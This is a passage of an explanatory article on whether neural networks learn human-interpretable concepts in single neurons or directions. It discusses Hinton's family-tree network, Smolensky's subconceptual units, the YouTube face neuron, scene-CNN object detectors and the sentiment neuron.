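# Whether neural networks learn interpretable internal semantics, and how that assumption changed

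## What it would mean for a network's parts to have meanings

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through many simple units. Training on examples sets the strength of the connections between these units, and no programmer decides what each unit is for. Researchers have often assumed that a network trained on a hard task nevertheless develops parts that stand for things people have words for, such as edges, whiskers or cats. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) reconstructed the reasoning as follows. Networks perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people rely on concepts to perform them. The networks must therefore have developed the same concepts and hold them somewhere in their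 weights, units or layers.

The assumption is about learned semantics, meaning a reliable relation that training forms between a part of a network and a concept people can name. Whether networks have learned semantics depends a good deal on which parts one examines and how strict the relation must be, and researchers have differed on both.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron, or unit, computes a single number from the numbers that reach it. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

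a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, g is the fixed function, and a is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for g leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

A layer is a set of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A hidden layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each image, which form a vector, or a point in a 500-dimensional space.

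A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in the layer, such as 0.8 for neuron 12, 0.5 for neuron 40 and -0.3 for neuron 77. Multiplying each neuron's activation on an image by its weight and adding the results gives one number. A researcher can check whether that number rises when whiskers are in view, just as with a single neuron, which is itself a direction with only one non-zero weight.

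In supervised training, the usual form, people supply inputs together with the correct outputs. The network produces an output for each input, and a loss function measures how far it is from the correct one as a number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process repeats many times. People choose what the input and output numbers refer to, such as pixel brightness and animal names, but the weights in between take whatever values reduced the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

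### Local and distributed codes

If training does produce concepts inside a network, the network could represent them in more than one way. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described a local code as one that gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed code, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities.

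A local code is easier to read because the network's layout mirrors the knowledge it stores, but Hinton and colleagues argued that a distributed code makes better use of the hardware. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, this strengthens the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit unchanged, so any inference about gorillas needs extra machinery. In a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, so changing the connections for chimpanzees also shifts the network's response to gorillas. Similarly, a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it a little more likely that gorillas do too.

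The word "distributed" covers codes that differ greatly in how readable they are. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, illustrates this with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. Another code uses eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so a red circle activates two of them. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off switches have sixteen settings, but then no neuron has a meaning anyone could describe. Olah also shows a mixed code in which green makes neurons A and B fire together and a square makes D and E fire together. In that code, the sum of A and B, which is a direction, means green, although neuron A alone does not.

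In the eight-neuron code, "red" has its own neuron but "red circle" does not. A network's neurons can therefore have meanings even if its code is distributed, so we need to ask which concepts have their own neurons. The mixed code is also a small-scale illustration of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

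### Three claims that are easily run together

The assumption that networks learn interpretable semantics includes at least three claims of different strength. The concept claim is that networks learn at least some of the concepts people have. The neuron claim is that single neurons represent those concepts. The direction claim is that directions in activation space represent them, whether or not those directions match single neurons.

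If a researcher searches a layer and finds no neuron that tracks whiskers, that counts against the neuron claim, at least for whiskers in that layer. A weighted sum of forty neurons might still track whiskers very well, as A plus B tracks green. Even if no weighted sum does, the network might have learned what whiskers are and stored that knowledge in some other form. Barez and colleagues allow that curved surfaces in the space of activations could represent a concept, and Freiesleben mentions the possibility that a network learns human concepts but stores them holistically, across the whole network.

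If a single neuron represents whiskers, then a direction does too, and the network has learned the concept. But proof that a network has learned the concept doesn't show where in the network to look for it. Freiesleben, for example, found mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts, but very weak evidence that single units represent them. He thought networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

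Much also depends on what "concept" means. Freiesleben describes what concepts do instead of defining them. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can perform certain tasks with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, as distinct and reusable units of information that may have no natural description in human language. Even if a network were full of concepts with no such description, the concept claim could still be true, because it requires only some overlap with human concepts.

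### When a part represents a concept

Engineers and philosophers use "represent" in different senses, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) traces much of the confusion to this difference. In the functional sense, common in AI research and neuroscience, a representation is an internal state that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve some goal. In the relational sense, which philosophers of science apply to models, a representation resembles or corresponds to something in the world. A simple regression equation represents in the relational sense because nearly every variable in it stands for something measured. Physicists have also modelled fluids as particles moving between points on a grid, which reproduces the large-scale flow even though the grid's points and edges match nothing in a real liquid.

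Duede takes it as obvious that networks represent functionally. He accepts that the input and output layers also represent relationally, by standing for things in the world, but he finds no good reason to believe that the hidden units do, so he places networks nearer to the grid than to the regression. Part of his case relies on a strong reading of "distributed", on which every weight contributes to everything the network represents. On that reading, adding one training example or training the network again from scratch changes what every unit contributes, so the content of any single unit is accidental. This argument counts against the idea that hidden units must have fixed meanings, but it counts less against the finding that a particular trained network happens to contain a whisker neuron. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks are as thoroughly distributed as the strong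 reading requires.

Freiesleben turned the question into something an experimenter can check. On his definition, a model represents a learned concept C in a part U if the part meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: U is active when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role of C in the model's prediction.

Freiesleben gives the example of addition. A part of a network represents addition if it becomes active each time the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. A part can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and he regards perfect representation as the exception. He developed the definition mainly for classifiers, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts it for large language models.

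Taken literally, coactivation is too easy to satisfy, because a neuron that fires on every image also fires on every image with whiskers. The part must also stay inactive when the feature is absent. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their example of a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large when the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things.

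Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, set a looser standard. They follow semiotics in defining semantics as the relation between a sign and what it signifies. They grant that hidden units are not ordinary signs, because the units correlate with meanings to varying degrees. But they note, following Wittgenstein, that everyday concepts also have blurred edges and that people use them productively. Whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" then depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept "whiskers". Their definition leaves out what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

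Browne and Swift complain that some researchers use "semantics" even more loosely, for any internal code, whether or not it maps to something a person could understand. In that sense every network learns semantics, so the claim that one does is trivial. They add that writers who want the narrower sense have had to use phrases like "semantically meaningful representations". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with an earlier critic that machine learning researchers now apply "representation" to practically any causal step between input and output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that "feature" may refer to: a neuron, a direction, an element that a separate model has extracted, and a component of a circuit. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the property of the input, such as the presence of whiskers, and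 to name the part of the network separately.

### A worked example: the whisker neuron

Imagine a network that recognises animals, and a set of 1,000 images of which 100 show whiskers. One hidden neuron behaves as follows.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No whiskers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The neuron fires on nine in ten of the whisker images, and two thirds of its firings (90 of 135) are correct, whereas a neuron firing at random would be right one time in ten. Yetman measures how much one thing indicates about another by their mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other. Knowing whether the neuron fired cuts the uncertainty about whiskers by more than half, from 0.47 bits to 0.20. The neuron means "whiskers" to a fair degree by Browne and Swift's standard, and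 it passes Freiesleben's coactivation test, though imperfectly.

The figure of two thirds depends on the images as well as on the neuron. If only 10 of the 1,000 images had shown whiskers, and the rates of hits and false alarms had stayed the same, only about 15% of the neuron's firings would have been to whiskers. The figure also assumes that the neuron is for detecting whiskers. If the 45 other images all show brooms and toothbrushes, one could equally call it an error-free detector of thin parallel lines. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a brain area that responds to faces and might respond just as strongly to electrical sockets that look like faces. If one considers only the information the response carries, it represents "face or socket" and is never mistaken. A response to a socket becomes a misrepresentation once one brings in a task that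 the response ought to serve, such as finding other people.

Now the researcher ablates the neuron, setting its output to zero, and runs the images again. The network recognises cats just as well as before. The neuron carries information about whiskers, but it fails the functional-role test because cat recognition does not depend on it.

Removing a neuron that fires on whiskers may leave cat recognition intact for more than one reason. To find out which applies, a researcher could edit the whiskers out of the cat photographs and see whether recognition suffers. If it does, the network relies on whiskers and must detect them through other neurons, perhaps several that duplicate one another, so that removing any one does no damage. The ablation result is then evidence against this neuron being where the network represents whiskers, but not against the claim that the network has learned the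 concept, and a direction across several neurons may still pass both tests. If recognition does not suffer, the network probably relies on ears or fur and does not use the whisker neuron for this task. Conversely, removing a neuron could ruin cat recognition even though the neuron fires on no pattern that anyone can name. Such a neuron would be a representation in Duede's functional sense but would have no learned semantics.

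The functional-role test matters more for directions than for neurons, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons but an unlimited number of directions, and almost any property will correlate with some of them. Olah's sixteen-neuron code has no neuron for red, but the sum of the four neurons for red shapes identifies red perfectly. Olah doubts that one should therefore say the code has a "red" feature.

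Real neurons can fall short on both counts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short descriptions, such as "days of the week", that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a weaker language model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from those with the best-scoring descriptions. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases its description covered, and only half of its firings were on words or phrases the description covered. To test for use, they gave the model prompts whose answer depended on the concept, such as asking for the year after a given year, and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match, but they found little or no such effect. The descriptions may be partly at fault, since a badly described neuron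 can still have a meaning. Huang and colleagues thought the important structure is probably more distributed, so single neurons would not reveal it.

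## The early presumption that networks discover concepts (1986–2015)

Researchers expected hidden neurons to have meanings long before large language models existed. An early reason was a network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on facts about two families. It was small enough to inspect by eye, and some of its hidden neurons came to track properties that were not in its inputs, such as a person's generation. By 2015 leading researchers were describing deep networks in general as building up from edges to objects, although they had never agreed on whether single neurons carried the meanings.

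### The family-tree network

Networks with distributed codes could already generalise sensibly, for example by applying what they had learned about chimpanzees to gorillas, but experimenters had assigned similar patterns to similar things by hand. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) tried to make a network learn its own patterns.

He used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, yielded 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to activate the output neurons for everyone who fitted, in this case Margaret and Jennifer.

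The network had five layers. The input layer contained 24 neurons for the person and 12 for the relationship, with one neuron active in each group. The person neurons fed a group of only six neurons, and the relationship neurons fed a separate group of six. Both groups fed a central layer of 12, followed by a layer of six and an output layer of 24, with one neuron for each possible answer. Because each person had a separate input neuron, all pairs of people started out equally similar. Colin's input was no closer to his sister Charlotte's than to that of an Italian from another generation. Hinton designed the inputs this way to remove any cue that might suggest the right features.

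He trained the network by backpropagation on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes. After each weight update he also shrank every weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. He added this step, known as weight decay, to make the weights easier to interpret. The network could reach negligible error without it in 573 passes, so some of the tidiness of the final weights came from the training procedure rather than the task.

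The six neurons that encoded the first person are unusually easy to interpret. Only one person input is active at a time, so each neuron has just 24 possible activations, and its weights from the 24 inputs determine how those activations differ. A reader can therefore see how a neuron responds to all 24 people by examining its weights, without sampling test cases.

Hinton described three of the six neurons. Neuron 1 mainly separated English people from Italians, while most of the others did not encode nationality. An English person and their Italian counterpart therefore had very similar codes, which let the network reuse what it learned about one family for the other. Neuron 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Neuron 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

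None of the six neurons encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He attributed this to the choice of relationships: words like "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six neurons that encoded the relationship represented only the sex of the answer. If he had included a word like "spouse", encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful. Training produced only the distinctions that helped with this particular set of questions, whereas a person describing the two families would probably mention sex early.

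Hinton tested generalisation on the four facts he had held back, running the whole procedure twice from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other, counting an answer as right only if the correct output neuron rose above 0.5 and all the others stayed below it. Four facts are very few, but a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done badly on them. In training, the first person in each held-out fact had appeared only with other answers, so that person was negatively correlated with the correct one. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the answer's counterpart in the other family, a trace of the shared structure.

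The evidence that the three neurons meet Freiesleben's coactivation condition is strong, because their weights show exactly when they respond. The evidence for the other condition, functional role, is less direct. The network certainly depended on the six neurons as a group, since all information about the first person had to pass through them, but Hinton did not switch off single neurons to see which answers failed. He relied instead on weight decay, reasoning that a weight's final size indicated how useful it was.

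The network supports the neuron claim for some concepts but not others. Generation and nationality had their own neurons, as "red" does in the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, but Colin was a pattern over six neurons. The training data was also exceptionally neat. Hinton had built two identical trees with no exceptions, and the network had to represent 24 people with only six neurons. A few clean distinctions may not account for everything in photographs or ordinary text.

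Hinton was cautious about meaning. He suggested listing the people for whom a neuron is active, to avoid what he called awkward questions about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each neuron then divides the people into two sets, and in a good code these divisions help to express the regularities of the domain. He concluded from the test results that the structure the network had extracted agreed with the structure people attribute to families. But he knew of no general theory of how a learner ought to generalise from examples, so he could show only that the procedure gave sensible results in particular cases.

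Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought the same network to a wider readership with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short *Nature* article that presented backpropagation as a general method. They wrote that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". The only result they reported on the held-out facts was that the network got all four right, which matches the better of Hinton's two runs.

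Their other main example fits less well with the idea that hidden neurons stand for familiar concepts. They trained a network with six on-off inputs and two hidden neurons to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its centre, which it learned to do after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each hidden neuron, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden neurons off. The sizes of the three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns had a different total and only its mirror image could cancel it. For any asymmetrical pattern, one of the two hidden neurons came on and suppressed the output.

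The solution is correct and easy to explain. Both hidden neurons are off when the pattern is symmetrical, but neither neuron alone stands for "symmetrical". Each fires on a set of asymmetrical patterns defined by a weighted sum, and English has no ordinary word for that set. A person would more likely compare the outer pair, then the next pair, then the inner pair.

### Whether a neuron could mean what a word means

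The neuron claim was already in dispute. Hinton and colleagues remarked in their 1986 chapter that many people simply assumed it was best to have one unit for each entity. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected that view for most of human thought. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he tried to state what connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, were committed to.

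One option, which he called the conceptual unit hypothesis, was that each unit means roughly what a word means and the connections between units reflect how strongly the concepts are associated. He objected that such a network would have too little computational power. Traditional programs for modelling thought used symbols with simple meanings, but they could perform complicated operations on them. A unit in a network can do little more than add up its inputs and pass on a number. If its meaning is also as simple as a word's, the network might explain how quickly people name words, but it could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

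Smolensky concluded that if the operations have to be simple, the meanings have to be complicated. He proposed that the concepts people consciously use are complex patterns of activity distributed over many "subconceptual" units. His example was a model of English past tenses in which the word "go" was a large pattern over fine-grained sound features. One of these was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few English speakers have ever thought about this feature, which describes a sequence of speech sounds.

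This position conflicts with the neuron claim but not the concept claim, because concepts still exist in the network as patterns. It is close to the direction claim, but Smolensky did not propose that a weighted sum of activations would be enough to detect each pattern. He expected exact laws to hold only for the units, and any description of the network in terms of concepts to be incomplete, informal or approximate.

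The family-tree network partly fits Smolensky's picture. It represents Colin as a pattern over units, as he would expect, but it also has a neuron dedicated to "generation", a word people consciously use to describe families. This does not refute his hypothesis, which concerned human intuition and skill, because we can't learn much about those from a network whose world contains only 24 people. Smolensky did not offer strong evidence for the hypothesis either. He wrote that he meant to formulate the approach, not argue for its merits, that it was not a consensus view, and that serious empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away. As one way forward, he suggested analysing the hidden units of trained networks to find out what they had learned to represent.

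### Layers of abstraction

Researchers struggled for years to train networks with many hidden layers. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) reports no success before 2006, except with a design called the convolutional network. The breakthrough was to train one layer at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network on the task. Deeper networks made a new version of the presumption attractive, in which each layer would hold more abstract concepts than the one before.

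Yoshua Bengio, one of the leaders of this revival, presented the discovery of concepts as an aim that had not yet been achieved. He said that no algorithm could infer enough semantic concepts to interact with most people using them. He described the purpose of deep learning as discovering abstractions automatically, "from the lowest level features to the highest level concepts". An abstraction could be a category such as MAN or any other feature computed from sensory data, whether or not it had a name. He thought that words might help in guessing what the higher layers should represent, but that nobody knew the right representation in advance.

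Bengio favoured distributed codes, ideally with only a small share of the neurons active at once, and did not make the neuron claim either. These codes appealed partly because features could be reused. A layer that detects edges or object parts is useful for many tasks besides recognising a man, and the network could represent a new category as a new combination of features it already has.

He also hoped that each layer would further disentangle the factors of variation in the data, which are aspects of the world that can change separately, such as an object's position, its orientation and the lighting. Pixels mix these factors together. In a photograph of a face, moving a lamp changes the brightness of almost every pixel, and so does turning the head, so a viewer can't tell from any single pixel which of the two happened. In a fully disentangled code, moving the lamp would change one number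 and turning the head would change another. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013) hypothesized that the success of learning algorithms depends on the representation of the data because some representations "entangle and hide" the explanatory factors more than others.

Disentangling would support the neuron claim only if people could recognise the factors and each factor ended up in its own neuron rather than in a direction across several. People recognise lighting and position, but the separate factors in a photograph of a crowded street or a paragraph of text are less obvious. Researchers later proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentangling.

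By 2015 the tone was more confident. Deep networks had almost halved the error rates of competing methods in a 2012 image-recognition contest, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) surveyed the field for *Nature*. In their description of an image network, the first layer typically represents edges at particular places and angles, the second typically detects arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect whole objects. The wording becomes more tentative, from "typically" to "may" and "would", as the features get closer to human concepts. The review also gives a more modest general account, in which higher layers amplify the aspects of the input that matter for telling categories apart and suppress the rest, such as a dog's pose when the task is to distinguish a Samoyed from a white wolf. A layer could do this well without containing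 any feature that people have a word for.

The three made a stronger claim about language. A network that predicts the next word in a text turns each word into a vector, and they wrote that each active component of the vector "can be interpreted as a separate feature of the word". They called these features semantic, noted that the input did not explicitly contain them, and credited the 1986 *Nature* article with the first demonstration. Since each component is the activation of one neuron, this amounts to claiming that individual neurons can be interpreted.

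Their evidence from large networks does not show whether individual components of a vector have meanings. They reported that the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are very similar, as are those for "Sweden" and "Norway". This shows that the network has captured something about meaning, which supports the claim that networks learn concepts, but the similarity is between whole vectors. Rotating all the vectors together about the origin would keep every distance the same, so Tuesday would remain next to Wednesday, but each component would become a mixture of the old ones. In the family-tree network, Hinton had instead read the weights of individual neurons.

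Browne and Swift later cited both Bengio's monograph and the 2015 review for the claim that networks learn semantic features automatically. The claim fits the review's passage on words better than it fits the monograph, where Bengio was stating an aim.

### The face neuron and the "cat neuron"

The most direct evidence from this period for a high-level concept in a single neuron came from a very large experiment, mostly by researchers at Google. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contained faces. The researchers were inspired by the "grandmother neuron", a conjectured brain cell that responds only to one very specific thing, such as one's grandmother. People often call this the "cat neuron" paper because the network also responded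 to cat faces, but the main experiments concern human faces.

The training data were 10 million frames from YouTube videos, one frame per video, each 200 by 200 pixels. The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable weights, over ten times as many as other large networks of the time, and trained for three days on 1,000 machines. It was an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input. It consisted of three similar stages, and each stage learned by minimising, over its inputs x,

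‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The weights W₁ encode the input and the weights W₂ decode it, so the first term measures the stage's reconstruction error. In the second term, Hⱼ groups neighbouring features into a pooling unit, and the square root is that unit's activation, apart from the small constant ε. λ, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the penalty for having many pooling units active. Neither term refers specifically to faces, but the second favours codes in which few units respond to any one image, which may have made selective neurons more likely.

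Le and colleagues tested the neurons on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from one photo collection and the rest were random objects from another. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly.

| What classified the images | Accuracy |
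|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in a one-layer network | 71% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74% |
| Best neuron without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% |

Contrast normalisation is a step that adjusts each activation relative to its neighbours. The linear filters were samples from the training images.

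The neuron made about half as many mistakes as always answering "no face" would have. But a simple filter reached 74% accuracy, so some of the difference between the two collections of photographs was easy to detect. Le and colleagues also chose the neuron and its threshold using the same images they scored it on. This inflates its accuracy somewhat, although the one-layer network and the filters benefited from a similar selection.

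In a more informative comparison, the researchers used a standard face detector to remove every training image that contained a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best filter's. Most of the neuron's advantage therefore depended on the training images, and not just on the network's design or on differences between the two photo collections. But removing those images also removed much else that appears alongside faces, such as hair and shoulders, so the comparison does not establish that faces alone made the difference.

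Le and colleagues also collected the 48 test images that activated the neuron most and computed an artificial image to maximise its activation. Both the test images and the artificial image looked like faces to them, and they concluded from these images that the neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces". The neuron also kept responding when they shifted, resized or rotated faces, though they used only ten faces to test shifting and resizing and ten to test rotation.

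This states the neuron claim explicitly, but more strongly than the accuracy warrants. Nearly one in five classifications was wrong, on a test set in which 35% of images were faces. In the training frames, a face detector found faces in under 3% of small sampled patches. As with the whisker neuron, if faces were rarer and the rates of hits and false alarms stayed the same, a larger share of the neuron's firings would be wrong. Le and colleagues did not report removing the neuron to see what the network lost, so the evidence shows that the neuron responds to faces, but not what role it plays in the network. They did show that the network's features were useful as a whole, which could be true even if no single neuron meant anything. After further training with labels, the network classified images into 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best.

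### From success at a task to concepts

Hinton, like Le and colleagues, looked inside his network. Nobody had done this for most networks. People expected them to contain human concepts because of an inference that Freiesleben reconstructed, that a network that succeeds at a task has the concepts people use for it.

*Learning Deep Architectures*, a set of tutorial slides by Bengio and LeCun (2009), lists among its motivations that "Humans organize their ideas hierarchically", composing complex ideas from simpler ones. This is a reason to build networks with many layers, and it also supports the premise that people use concepts to perform tasks such as recognition. Browne and Swift give the typical application of this premise to networks, in which a network that recognises cats must have intermediate representations of whiskers and paws.

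The premise about people is uncertain. They can explain that a cat has whiskers, but that may not be how they recognised it. Smolensky had rejected the assumption that intuitive skill works with the concepts people use when they think consciously about a task. Bengio noted that people often do not know how to specify their higher-level abstractions in terms of what they see. If human recognition does not depend on whiskers and paws, a network could recognise cats as well as people do without depending on them either.

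A network may also do well on its training examples without having good internal representations. Bengio discussed experiments in which deep networks without layer-by-layer preparation reached zero error on their training examples. He thought this was probably because the top two layers could fit those examples alone, even when the lower layers had scrambled the input. Such networks did worse on new examples. Good results on new examples are therefore better evidence of good representations, but shortcuts may still produce them, just as a simple filter separated many of the faces Le and colleagues used from the other images.

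Even when a network truly solves a task, it may do so differently from a person. The symmetry detector classified every possible pattern correctly, but its hidden neurons computed weighted sums that no person would use. The family-tree network answered questions about brothers and aunts without encoding the sex of the person asked about. Both networks learned what their tasks required, which only partly overlapped with what a person would use.

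The inference is stronger when a network succeeds even though surface patterns are misleading. Hinton's network did this on the held-out facts, where direct correlations favored wrong answers. To answer correctly, it needed some form of the families' underlying structure, which includes each person's generation. Such a result can support the concept claim even if nobody examines the network's internals, provided that other ways of getting the answers can be ruled out. That is feasible with 24 people and 12 relationships but much harder with millions of photographs, because nobody can list all the regularities a network might use.

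The inference does not favour the neuron claim, because a network could give the same answers whether it stored a person's generation in one neuron or across all six. Davies and Khakzar point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that a one-to-one match between neurons and properties is "in no way guaranteed to hold". Researchers have to examine a network's neurons to find out whether it has such a match.

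## Evidence that single neurons match concepts (2009–2021)

Le and colleagues judged their face neuron partly by the test images that activated it most and by an artificial image computed to activate it. Researchers used the same two methods on many other networks and reported neurons for beds, review sentiment and Spider-Man. They later scored such matches systematically and switched neurons off to see what the network could no longer do. The neurons in these networks matched concepts much better than random directions did. But most matches were loose, and the networks usually relied on a small group of neurons for a task rather than on one.

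### Two ways to find out what a neuron responds to

The simpler method is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If 50 of the top 60 show lamps, the neuron probably has something to do with lamps. But this method does not easily separate things that occur together in photographs. The neuron might respond to the lampshade, the glow or the bedside table.

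The other method, activation maximisation, computes an image instead of searching for one. Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal described it in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined it. Whereas training adjusts the weights, activation maximisation leaves them alone and calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation of a chosen neuron. It usually starts from random noise and repeats the step

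x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it, and η is a small step size. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the activation rises fastest, so the procedure is a form of gradient ascent.

Optimising an image to activate a neuron, without other constraints, often produces noise that people can't interpret, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) note in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists several, including a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and a second network trained on real images. The resulting images are easier to recognise, but some of what viewers recognise may come from the constraints rather than the neuron.

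Freiesleben has further doubts. The image changes with the starting noise, the exact objective and the random seed. For one neuron, different runs produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People who expect to find a concept also tend to see one. Even a clear image doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

Gale and colleagues tested how recognisable the images are. They computed 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons in AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. Five or six people looked at each set and judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of neurons had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object, compared with 59% in the output layer. Each output neuron stands for a named category by design, so the method failed to reveal a known meaning for about four in ten of them.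 A failure is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no meaning, although failures were far more common in the hidden layers. The researchers also told viewers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron that detects stripes would have counted as uninterpretable.

### Neurons for beds, sentiment and Spider-Man

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network with AlexNet's architecture to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels covered only the scene, not the objects in it.

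They first tested which objects the network relied on, without examining its neurons. They removed one labelled object or region at a time from each correctly classified photograph, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, and paintings remained in 81% of the reduced art gallery images. This supports the concept claim regardless of where the network stores information about beds.

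Next they collected the 60 images that most activated each neuron and highlighted the regions that activated it. Online workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. In a late layer of 256 neurons, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding to a particular type. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of neurons that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). As in Hinton's family-tree network, the network learned the distinctions its task required.

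A theme that fits the top 60 images may not describe how the neuron responds to the rest. Gale and colleagues examined neurons in AlexNet using more than 700,000 images that the network had classified correctly. For one neuron, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75% test. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the neuron at all. A lower activation threshold includes most of the Monarchs, but then about 99% of the images above it show something else.

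As with the whisker neuron, that last figure partly reflects how rare the concept is, since fewer than one in 500 of the images show Monarchs. The neuron responds to something much more common in pictures of Monarchs than in other pictures, but its firing is poor evidence that a Monarch is present.

The best-known example from text is the "sentiment neuron", reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network, which processes text piece by piece and keeps a running summary of it, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The summary was held in 4,096 neurons. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the neurons' activations, with a penalty that encouraged it to rely on only a few. One neuron stood out, and a threshold on it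 alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. When the researchers held this neuron at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews, the reviews mostly came out positive or negative to match.

The neuron does well on both of Freiesleben's conditions, because it tracks sentiment and changing it changes what the network writes. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, announced in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

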